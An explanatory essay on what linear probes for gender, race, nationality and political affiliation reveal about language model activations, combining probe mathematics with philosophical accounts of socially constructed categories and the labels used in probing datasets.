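# What a linear probe for gender, race, nationality or political affiliation shows about a language model

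## Linear probes and socially constructed categories

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "woman" or "Republican", from those numbers. Researchers train probes to find out what information a model holds about the things and people in a text, including the person typing. Gender, race, nationality and political affiliation are harder cases than the tense of a verb, because people disagree about the boundaries of these categories and what makes someone a member.

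Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report a typical result in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They generated 2,500 short dialogues in which an imaginary user states a gender, a race and a social class, in sentences such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They included the neighbours so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting a demographic word somewhere in the text. They then ran the dialogues through four open models and trained a probe for each attribute. In the three larger models, the gender probe distinguished "user is a woman" from "user is a man" with a score above 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

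Something inside these models clearly differs between the two kinds of dialogue. To identify it, we need to know what numbers a probe takes as input, how it combines them, and what the label "woman" stands for.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. In GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested, the list has 2,880 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token's list separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there, which Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write as

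r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾

where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the list that enters layer l and Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's contribution. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more linear step converts it into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and token. The activation at "nurse" depends on the words that came before it. Because attention carries information forward, the activation at the last token can hold traces of a word from several sentences earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained a probe on the last token's activation at every layer and kept the layer that did best, which was layer 20 of 40 in the model Magistral.

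### What a linear probe computes

Write x₁, …, x_d for the values in an activation. A linear probe has one weight for each value and a constant b, and computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The second formula converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1, the probe's estimated probability that the label is "woman". *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used essentially this form on the 5,120 values of LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Training the probe does not change the model, and the model's replies do not depend on the probe.

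Training a probe requires a labelling function, a rule that gives each text a value for the concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can therefore find only concepts that someone has already defined precisely enough to build a dataset.

The weights form a list as long as the activation, so they can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a direction. Researchers commonly find it in one of two ways. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probabilities p fit the training labels as closely as possible. Difference in means involves no fitting and subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two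 groups, while logistic regression uses every training example and can separate the groups better when their centres are a poor guide to how they differ.

Suppose an activation had only two values. Both rise with the length of the user's message, but the second is also higher when the label is "woman".

| Dialogue | Label | First value | Second value | Score along (0, 2) | Score along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
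| A, short | woman | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| B, long | woman | 3 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| C, short | man | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D, long | man | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The women average (2, 4) and the men (2, 2), so the difference in means is (0, 2). Along that direction, A, a short message from a woman, and D, a long message from a man, both score 6, so it can't separate them. Logistic regression separates them by subtracting length. Its weights converge to the direction (−1, 1), along which both women score 2 and both men 0. With weights (−4, 4) and a constant of −4, the probe gives the women a probability of about 0.98 and the men about 0.02.

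The probe gives the first value a substantial weight here, even though that value has the same average for women and men and carries no information about gender. The probe uses it only to cancel out length. So a large weight on part of an activation is not evidence that gender is "stored" there, and a list of weights describes the category poorly.

The two directions also have different effects when researchers add them to an activation to try to steer a model. Adding (0, 2) to C gives (1, 3), which is A. Adding (−1, 1) to C gives (0, 2), a point unlike any dialogue in the data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a similar difference in real models with true and false statements. Difference-in-means probes classified the statements about as accurately as logistic regression did, but their directions had more influence on the output.

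Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why the two recipes are not interchangeable. A mean difference is a displacement from one activation to another, while probe weights are a rule for scoring activations. If the second value in the example were ten times larger everywhere, the mean difference would grow to (0, 20), but the weights would have to shrink to (−1, 0.1) to give the same scores. A phrase like "the model's gender direction" is therefore incomplete without the recipe used to find it.

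### AUROC and held-out data

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report their result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, counting a tie as half. There are four woman–man pairs in the invented dialogues. Along (0, 2), B scores higher than both men, A scores higher than C, and A ties with D, so the AUROC is 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. Along (−1, 1), both women score higher than both men, so the AUROC is 1.

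Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off as well as the order of the scores, while AUROC depends only on the order. Chen and colleagues report a best accuracy of 0.94 for gender, which cannot be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.98.

Neither measure is very informative when computed on the examples that trained the probe. GPT-OSS has 2,880 values per activation, and there were 2,500 dialogues. With more values than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly under any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on data held back from training. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of their conversations and tested on the other 20%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split their data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been the test set once, and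 averaged the results.

Held-out testing exposes a probe that has memorised individual examples, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole dataset, such as a topic that always goes with one label, because the held-out data contains the same pattern. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model and the data used for the probe. A figure of 0.98 applies to one combination of these and might not hold if any of them changes.

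### From the gender direction to the linear representation hypothesis

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in a word embedding, a table that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The program word2vec had computed their table from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's produces analogies. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

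Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction by subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each of ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John. The ten differences were not parallel, but a single axis accounted for most of the variation among them. When they placed occupations on the simpler she–he axis, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" towards the "he" end.

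They also asked crowdworkers for two sets of words, one gendered by definition (such as "waitress") and one gendered by stereotype (such as "sewing" or "football"). They then sorted each word by whether it lay closer to "she" or to "he". This sorting agreed with the crowdworkers on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. A direction made from two pronouns therefore picked up constituents of gender (features that partly make up the category on some account of it) and correlates (features that merely tend to occur with it) about equally well. To tell the two sets apart, they needed a second, separately learned direction and examples that people had already sorted.

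Later work generalised the idea into the linear representation hypothesis. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch state it as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a representation space. This hypothesis is the usual justification for using a linear probe. Saurez and colleagues support it with an argument from the architecture of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They argue that parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, and that whatever such a map reads out must lie in the same subspace in every context.

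The linear representation hypothesis is popular, but its scope is not fully settled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction. Counterexamples have refuted this version. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

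Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. They also separate two claims that the literature often merges. A feature is decodable if a probe can recover it from activations, but the model uses the feature only if changing it inside the model changes the output accordingly. The feature needs to be specified because studies use "gender" for different things. One study in their survey tested whether "king" could become "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". A direction for one need not be a direction for the other.

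### What it means for a category to be socially constructed

Researchers have also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places named in a text. Anyone who doubts one of those labels can check it on a map. Race and gender labels are harder to check because there are several standards for assigning them, and those standards conflict.

A category is socially constructed when belonging to it depends at least partly on people's rules, customs and habits of treating one another. Money is the standard example. A banknote is printed paper that counts as money because people accept it and institutions back it, and that status has real effects, such as letting people buy food.

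Changes in racial categories show the role of social practice in defining them. The 1930 United States census listed "Mexican" as a race, and the next census dropped it. In 2024 the federal government adopted a separate category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom its earlier standards had counted as White. People's ancestry had not changed in either case. Yet when landlords turn applicants away or police officers decide whom to stop based on such classifications, the consequences for income, health and safety are real.

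A socially constructed category can be real, and people can't necessarily change category at will. Bodies can also matter, since social practices can be based on ancestry, skin colour or anatomy. Philosophers disagree about what race and gender consist in, and therefore about which features are part of these categories and which only correlate with them.

Labeling data is difficult in practice because a person's category can refer to at least three different facts: how they describe themselves (self-identification), how others classify them (ascription), and what an institution records (administrative category). For many people the three agree, but the following invented cases show how they can differ.

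| | Self-identification | Ascription | Administrative category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | A person describes themselves as non-binary | A shop assistant calls them "sir" | Their passport has an F |
| Race | A woman with one Black and one White parent calls herself mixed | Strangers treat her as Black | An old hospital record lists her as White |
| Nationality | A man from Glasgow calls himself Scottish | Abroad, people hear his accent and take him for Irish | His passport is British |
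| Party | A voter tells a pollster that she is an independent | Her neighbour sees her truck and takes her for a Republican | The voter roll has her as a Democrat |

Sometimes one of the boxes does not exist. Texas, for instance, does not register voters by party.

The labels in probing datasets often fit none of the columns well. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write conversations for a user of a specified gender, and used that gender as the label. They then had GPT-4 classify the imagined users, and its answers matched the labels 93% of the time. No one in this process identified their own gender. The nearest human equivalent is ascription, since one model wrote a user to fit a gender and another assigned a gender to that user. Chen and colleagues initially included non-binary users but removed them after finding, among other problems, that the generated conversations and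 the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's dialogues imitate self-identification by having an imaginary user say "I'm a woman". When the researchers later tested names, they took their labels from census lists of common male and female names, which are aggregated administrative records. The labels are "male" and "female" in both cases.

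### What a successful probe might be tracking

If a man tells a chatbot that he works as a nurse and is choosing a crib with his husband, a gender probe might give "woman" a high probability. Whether this is an error depends on what the probe tracks, and there are at least five possibilities. They imply the same label for most texts, so a high average score cannot show which one the probe tracks.

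The probe may track particular words. It could depend entirely on "husband", for example, and its score might collapse if the user wrote "spouse" instead. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well wording alone predicts user attributes in Chen and colleagues' data. A classifier that counted short runs of text, with no access to the model's activations, reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98 across the four attributes, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the published probes. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, and Garg concludes that scores on them can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents anything more about its users.

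A probe may instead track a mix of cues, meaning anything in a text from which a reader might infer a category. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) studies four kinds: first names, dialect, earlier conversation and outright statements. A probe may not detect all cues equally well. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes distinguished women-associated from men-associated writing style with an accuracy of 0.988, but identified the gender of the name at the end of the message with an accuracy of only 0.717. The mix of cues can also depend on accidents of the dataset. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained a probe for "White" on indirect mentions of language and country in clinical text. The probe's direction pointed towards words for Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients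 in that dataset.

A stereotype is a more organised possibility, in which the nurse and the crib count towards "woman" because of a shared expectation about women. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández find in *Reading Between the Prompts* that models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied their gender probe to users who mentioned only a job. In Qwen, the probe's readings rose with the real share of women in the occupation (a rank correlation of 0.87). But most occupational stereotypes roughly follow the workforce, so this correlation cannot show whether the model is using a stereotype or a fair estimate of the odds.

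The probe may also be recovering the classification that a typical writer would make. Models learn from text that people wrote, and writers classify people by gender whenever they call them "he" or "she". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this for OLMo, whose training data is public. They sampled passages that mention an occupation and had GPT-5 mark the gender of the person in each from pronouns, names and similar signs. The share of women in an occupation's passages correlated at 0.80 with the gender the probe read from OLMo's activations. If the probe recovers the gender that writers ascribe to people, "woman" may correctly describe what most writers would assume about the nurse with a husband.

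Finally, the probe might track the person's own membership, in any of the three senses. Showing this would require labels from actual people and a probe that stays accurate when the cues are misleading. Early results are modest. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to predict users' demographic groups from two conversation datasets. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the largest group. A model computes its activations from the text, so, as Garg notes, they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. If nothing the nurse types distinguishes him from a woman with the same job and plans, a probe cannot tell them apart.

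## What the labels stand for

Suppose a gender probe assigns "woman" to a nurse with a husband, and the nurse describes himself as a man. The probe is wrong if its label stands for how he describes himself, but may be right if the label stands for what most readers would assume. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about which facts make someone a woman, or Black, and each answer changes which features of a text state those facts and which only correlate with them.

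### Rival accounts of gender and race

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, defines both categories by social position. On her account, someone is a woman if people regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction, if the dominant ideology of her society marks people with those features out for subordinate positions, and if these two facts play a part in her actual subordination. The definition of a man has the same form, with privilege in place of subordination. A group is racialised when people treat its members as subordinate or privileged because of bodily features they take as evidence of ancestry in some region. Whether a group is racialised therefore depends on time and place. Haslanger mentions that Americans once racialised the Irish, Italians and Germans but no longer do.

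Under this definition, a female person whom nobody subordinates on account of her sex is not a woman, which many people reject. Haslanger accepts this, and even hopes for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females. She is asking which concept would be most useful in fighting injustice, so she isn't trying to match ordinary usage, though critics object that hardly anyone uses the word this way. She allows that other purposes call for other definitions. Likewise, a dataset label that suits a study of discrimination may be a bad guide to someone's pronouns.

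Sen and Wasow (2016, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*) break race into elements rather than treating it as a single fact. A list quoted in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow 2015) includes skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow take this approach because experimenters can't assign people a race at random, but they can assign a racial cue, such as the name on a job application, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element. Which elements matter also varies by country. According to slides by Wasow and Sen (2025, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*), skin tone explains more economic variation than racial categories do in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala. Pepinsky (2014, *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*) endorsed the approach but doubted that changing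 one element amounts to changing race, since it might only change the conditions under which people encounter race.

Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, ask who is doing the classifying. Drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, they split self-identification and ascription further:

- Racial identity is the group a person feels that she belongs to.
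- Self-classification is the box she ticks, which depends on the boxes available.
- Observed race is what others take her to be, either from appearance alone or from interaction, where accent and language count too.
- Reflected race is what she believes others take her to be.
- Phenotype covers features such as skin colour and hair texture.

The race a person reports can differ from the race others observe, and the two are associated with different outcomes. A landlord who turns callers away because of their accents is acting on observed race, so a study that groups the callers by self-reported race could understate the disparity.

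Some philosophers deny that race is a social construction. Sceptics such as Kwame Anthony Appiah hold that there are no races, because nothing in the world can do everything people expect race to do. Population naturalists hold that there could be genetic groupings of humans that merit being called races. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites Quayshawn Spencer's proposal that races are human continental populations, which are overlapping genetic clusters useful in population genetics. Spencer later accepted several notions of race at once.

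Race labels would still carry information if either sceptics or naturalists about race were right. A sceptic can read them as records of how people classify one another, which is a real practice even if it rests on a mistake. A naturalist can read them as rough evidence of ancestry. On the naturalist's reading, names and dialects only correlate with race, so a probe that responds to them tracks race indirectly at best.

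### Why race and sex cannot be varied alone

Many tests for unfairness check whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group and everything else had stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of an algorithm that rejects a loan application from Nora, and ask whether it would have accepted her application if she had not been Latina. They argue that this question can require an incoherent theory of race, because someone first has to say what Nora would be like if only her race were different.

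Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and arrows from both to admission. A researcher can then ask what would happen if an applicant's sex changed while the department stayed the same. That question only makes sense if the diagram is modular, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the others.

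Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this, and they explain why by analogy. Suppose that all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a Saturday service at a temple. In a modular diagram, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. But Mass and the authority of the Pope help make up Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen make up water; they do not cause it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that a single Catholic can skip Mass, because their claim is about the category. In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so people do not discriminate on the basis of "sex on its own", stripped of such associations.

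Mossé and colleagues turn the objection into an argument with three premises, which they call the modularity problem:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, so that it is possible to change race alone.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular: changing it also changes features that help to make it up.
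4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

One common reply is to study the effect of perceived race, which is easier to change than race itself, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) do in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. Mossé and colleagues reply that the same problem arises for perceived race, since perceptions of race are bound up with perceptions of names and schools. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger restores modularity by treating a name as a signal of race and not as part of it. Mossé and colleagues argue that this requires a "thin" constructionism, on which only appearance and ancestry make up race, and that this amounts to rejecting the third premise. *Causal agnosticism about race*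 defends a more cautious view, that the conditions for inferring that something is a cause often fail for race, so it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause.

### Race as a high-level variable

Mossé and colleagues keep all three premises and reject an unstated one, that every relevant variable has to sit in the same model. They begin with a bird that someone has trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson tile, it does so because the tile is crimson, and also because the tile is red. A single model that contained both colour and shade would not be modular, since nobody can turn a tile from red to blue without changing its shade. So they use two models. In the low-level model shade causes pecking, and in the high-level model colour does. An alignment τ translates the values of one into the values of the other:

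τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red,  τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

The alignment is causally consistent if intervening and then translating to the high-level model gives the same result as translating first and then intervening. For example, repainting a crimson tile cyan stops the pecking. This translates to a change from red to blue, which also stops the pecking in the high-level model. Consistency would fail if the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, because the effect of turning a blue tile red would then depend on the shade of red.

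On this proposal, race relates to its constituents as red relates to crimson. Changing someone's race always means changing some of the constituents, but this is not a problem because modularity only has to hold within each model.

Their main example is a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. To read this as an effect of race, a researcher needs an alignment between CVs and races. The table below applies two crude alignments to an invented case with a name, a college and a neighbourhood. One goes by the majority of the three features, and the other by the name alone. Howard, in the table, is a historically Black university.

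| CV | Name | College | Neighbourhood | Race by majority of features | Race by name | Callbacks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Greg | Harvard | Mostly White | White | White | 12 |
| B | Jamal | Harvard | Mostly White | White | Black | 8 |
| C | Greg | Howard | Mostly Black | Black | White | 10 |
| D | Jamal | Howard | Mostly Black | Black | Black | 6 |

Under the majority rule, there are four ways to change "White" to "Black". Going from A to D loses six callbacks, going from A to C or from B to D loses two, and going from B to C gains two. The effect of race changes sign, so this alignment is far from consistent. Under the name rule, the four changes lose four, six, two and four callbacks. These effects still vary, but all four are losses and are closer to their average.

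Mossé and colleagues think it is largely an empirical question whether race groups its constituents well enough to work as a cause. In the invented case, the name rule fits better because this employer reacts mostly to names. That is a finding about the employer, and it would be odd to conclude from it that being Black is only a matter of having a certain name.

Their method also requires a good deal of normative judgement. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) involved an employer who had fired a gay man. The US Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. A causal model can represent either comparison, but choosing between them means deciding whether norms about whom men should love are part of gender,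 and who is entitled to the same treatment as whom.

Even a feature that is part of the category may be worth holding fixed. Mossé and colleagues imagine an auditor who sends a man and a woman to job interviews, both in skirts. The auditor can agree that dress is part of gender and still choose this comparison to learn how employers treat men who break the norm. Few real people may match CV B, so someone also has to decide whether their treatment matters to the question. Deciding how close to consistent an alignment has to be is also partly a normative judgement.

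Whoever chooses the dataset's labels similarly decides, knowingly or not, whether a race probe should respond to the words "Howard University".

### What five kinds of label record

| Source of the label | What it records | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A stated identity ("I'm Black") | How a user describes herself, in words she chose | A researcher invented the user, so there is no one for the statement to be true of |
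| A name that is typical of one group in the census | How most people with that name classified themselves | A White man is called Washington |
| A clinician's note | What someone at a hospital wrote down | The file still has an F for a patient who has since transitioned |
| Party registration | Which party a voter chose on an official form | A conservative registers as a Democrat because the Democratic primary decides every local race |
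| A legislator's voting score | How often she voted with which colleagues | A left-wing member votes against her own party's bill because it is too timid |

The choice of label can greatly affect a probe's score. In Wasow and Sen's table of surnames, about 75% of people called Jefferson are Black. If a dataset labels every Jefferson "Black", a probe that has memorised the surname would get a perfect score on them, while a probe that recovered the race each person reports would agree with the labels only about 75% of the time.

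Clinical records mix several of the dimensions of race that Hanna and colleagues distinguish, because a clerk may have asked the patient or judged by appearance. Hanna and colleagues cite studies in which people's self-identification differed from their medical records and death certificates. On gender, Albert (2022) argues in *Sex trouble* that medical systems wrongly treat sex and gender as "binary, static, and concordant". A probe that predicts such labels accurately may have learned how record-keepers classify people.

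The political labels also differ in that they record an act, registering with a party, rather than describe a person's views. In many US states, registration determines which primary a voter can take part in, which gives people a reason to register with a party they don't support. Registration also stays on the roll after a voter's views change.

Voting scores avoid this because they are based on what politicians do. DW-NOMINATE, the best-known one, places members of Congress on a scale from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) using only their recorded votes. A member who opposes her party from the left casts the same vote as the conservatives who oppose it from the right, and this can pull her score towards the centre. Still, votes are plausibly part of a politician's affiliation, so this may be the best of the five labels for the people it covers, though they include hardly any chatbot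 users.

### When the label changes and the people do not

Race labels in American data usually follow the government's official categories, which the government revises. Until 1960, census interviewers generally decided a person's race. That year's census began asking people to identify their own race, which Hanna and colleagues treat as a change in what the census was measuring. A 1977 federal standard listed five groups, including Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic origin an ethnicity rather than a race, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, and let people choose more than one race.

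The March 2024 revision moved people of Middle Eastern or North African descent out of "White" and merged race and ethnicity into a single question with seven categories. A man who used to answer "Hispanic" to one question and "White" to the next can now tick "Hispanic or Latino" alone.

Federal agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the new categories. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standard, extended the deadline by six months. That December the government's chief statistician said the administration was reviewing the revision, which was still in force at the start of 2026. Until agencies switch, their datasets may still use the 1997 categories.

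A change like this alters a probe even if the model and the texts stay the same. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts labelled "White", ten of them about people of Middle Eastern descent. At one position in the activation, those ten average 7 and the other ninety average 2, so the whole group averages 2.5. Relabelling the ten lowers the "White" average to 2. Any difference-in-means direction that uses the group changes too, and the weights of a logistic regression may also change. Two teams could therefore publish different "White" directions for the same model, each correct for its own labels. Mickel (2024) argues more generally that ill-defined racial categories affect datasets and model performance.

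### What binary coding does to a score

Many probing datasets allow only two label values. In *Gender, Sex, and the Constraints of Machine Learning Methods*, Lockhart attributes part of machine learning's trouble with gender to the appeal of a simple, unambiguous, binary variable. Binary coding affects how to read a linear score, particularly near the middle of the range.

An activation might contain one value, f, that rises with evidence that the user is a woman, and another, m, that rises with evidence that the user is a man. A probe trained only on clear cases of each would learn something like s = f − m, which it converts into a probability of "woman".

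| What the text conveys about the user | f | m | Score s | Probability of "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| A man | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unknown, because the clues conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Not mentioned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An output of 0.5 means the model is unsure when the clues conflict, but not when the user is both a woman and a man. Training one probe for "woman" and another for "man" would separate these two cases, but it would not separate a user who says they are neither from a user who never mentions gender. A real model may well represent that difference, but a probe can learn to read it only from examples with the right labels. Chen and colleagues had no such examples because they dropped non-binary users from their data.

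A text that never mentions gender won't necessarily score at the midpoint. If most of the training examples are women, the constant in the probe's formula tends to shift, and the probe can classify such a text as "probably a woman".

Adding more categories helps only to a limited extent, because probes for several races usually produce probabilities that must add up to 1. A probe might give 0.5 for Black and 0.5 for White to a user who says she is both, and the same scores to a user who is only one of them but whose text doesn't make clear which. Party labels have the same weakness. A scale from Democrat to Republican can place a committed centrist at the same point as a socialist who despises both parties or a user whose text has nothing to do with politics.

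### When a direction represents a category

Suppose that the labels are settled and the probe does well. Does its direction represent the category? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science, which she offers as building blocks of a theory and not as a strict definition:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
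- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

In one of her invented examples, a model is given the sentence "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and outputs that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it outputs that the doctor was unwell. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. This would be true only if activations carried information about the doctor's gender, later layers used that information to interpret the pronoun, and the model could be wrong, as it would be if the doctor were a woman.

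A probe's score is direct evidence only of what information a model's activations contain. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

On some theories, carrying information about something is nearly enough to represent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses this tradition, which starts from cases such as smoke carrying information about fire. These theories have trouble explaining error, because strictly nothing can carry the information that there is a fire when there isn't one. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period, after which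 it can be wrong. If a language model's training counts as such a period, a gender direction would represent whatever it tracked in the training text, which could easily be the gender that writers ascribed to people rather than how those people described themselves.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of Harding's proposal. It argues that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory, and that the possibility of misrepresentation should not be among the criteria. The first objection has some philosophical force. But someone checking a model for discrimination may still prefer the task-specific claim, because a model could use gender to interpret pronouns and ignore it when assessing a loan.

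The concept of misrepresentation is harder to give up for contested categories, because using it requires deciding what the label means. Harding assumes that every input has a true distribution over the labels. In another of her examples, a model mistakes the noun "waltzes" for a verb, and a grammarian can say what the right answer was. For the nurse with a husband, whether the same activation misrepresents him depends on whether someone chooses the label to mean his own description of himself or what readers assume.

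*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probing recovers concepts, such as *cat*, and not propositions, such as *the cat sat on the mat*, although more elaborate probes can recover some propositions. A direction for "woman" therefore does not necessarily show that the model represents the user as a woman. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave their imaginary users neighbours for this reason.

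In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the requirements for beliefs about whether sentences are true, but these carry over to categories with some adjustment. Judging accuracy requires deciding whose classification is correct. Judging coherence, meaning whether related readings fit together, requires deciding which combinations are possible. For example, high readings for both "Black" and "White" would be a contradiction if the labels allow only one race per person, but would correctly describe many people if the labels allow several.

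Uniformity depends less on such decisions. It requires a representation to work the same way across domains, so a direction for gender should work whether the evidence is a pronoun, a name or a writing style. The probes in *It's How You Ask* did not meet this requirement, since they identified gendered writing style far better than the gender of a name.

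## Reading gender and race from activations

Much of the work on reading a chatbot user's gender builds on the 2024 dashboard study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, who trained two kinds of probe on LLaMa2Chat-13B. The reading probes used the activation at the end of a sentence added to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", where the model is about to name a gender. The control probes used the activation at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, which Garg compared with those of a wording-only classifier, and the control probes reached 0.91 to 0.96.

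The control probes are better evidence about ordinary chats, because a reading probe may detect a guess that the model makes only when the added sentence prompts it. But the wording-only classifier did better than the control probes on all four attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that the conversations convey the user's gender mostly through stereotypes, so the data cannot be used to separate the effect of a stereotype from that of anything else. The dashboard results could come from a probe that tracks particular words, a mix of cues or a stereotype.

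### Synthetic users and real ones

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on several open-weight chatbots (models whose weights anyone can download). They then applied probes trained only on synthetic conversations to Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. The probes matched the reported gender 89.5% of the time.

The labels here come from the writers' self-identification, and the result shows that the probes had learned cues that also occur in real writing. It is weaker evidence that they track group membership. If 80% of the writers were men, a probe that always answered "man" would score 80%, and some probes of this kind strongly favor that answer. *What gives you away* replicates the dashboard probes on a small Llama model and reports that the gender probe assigned a 0.94 probability of "male" to a neutral question.

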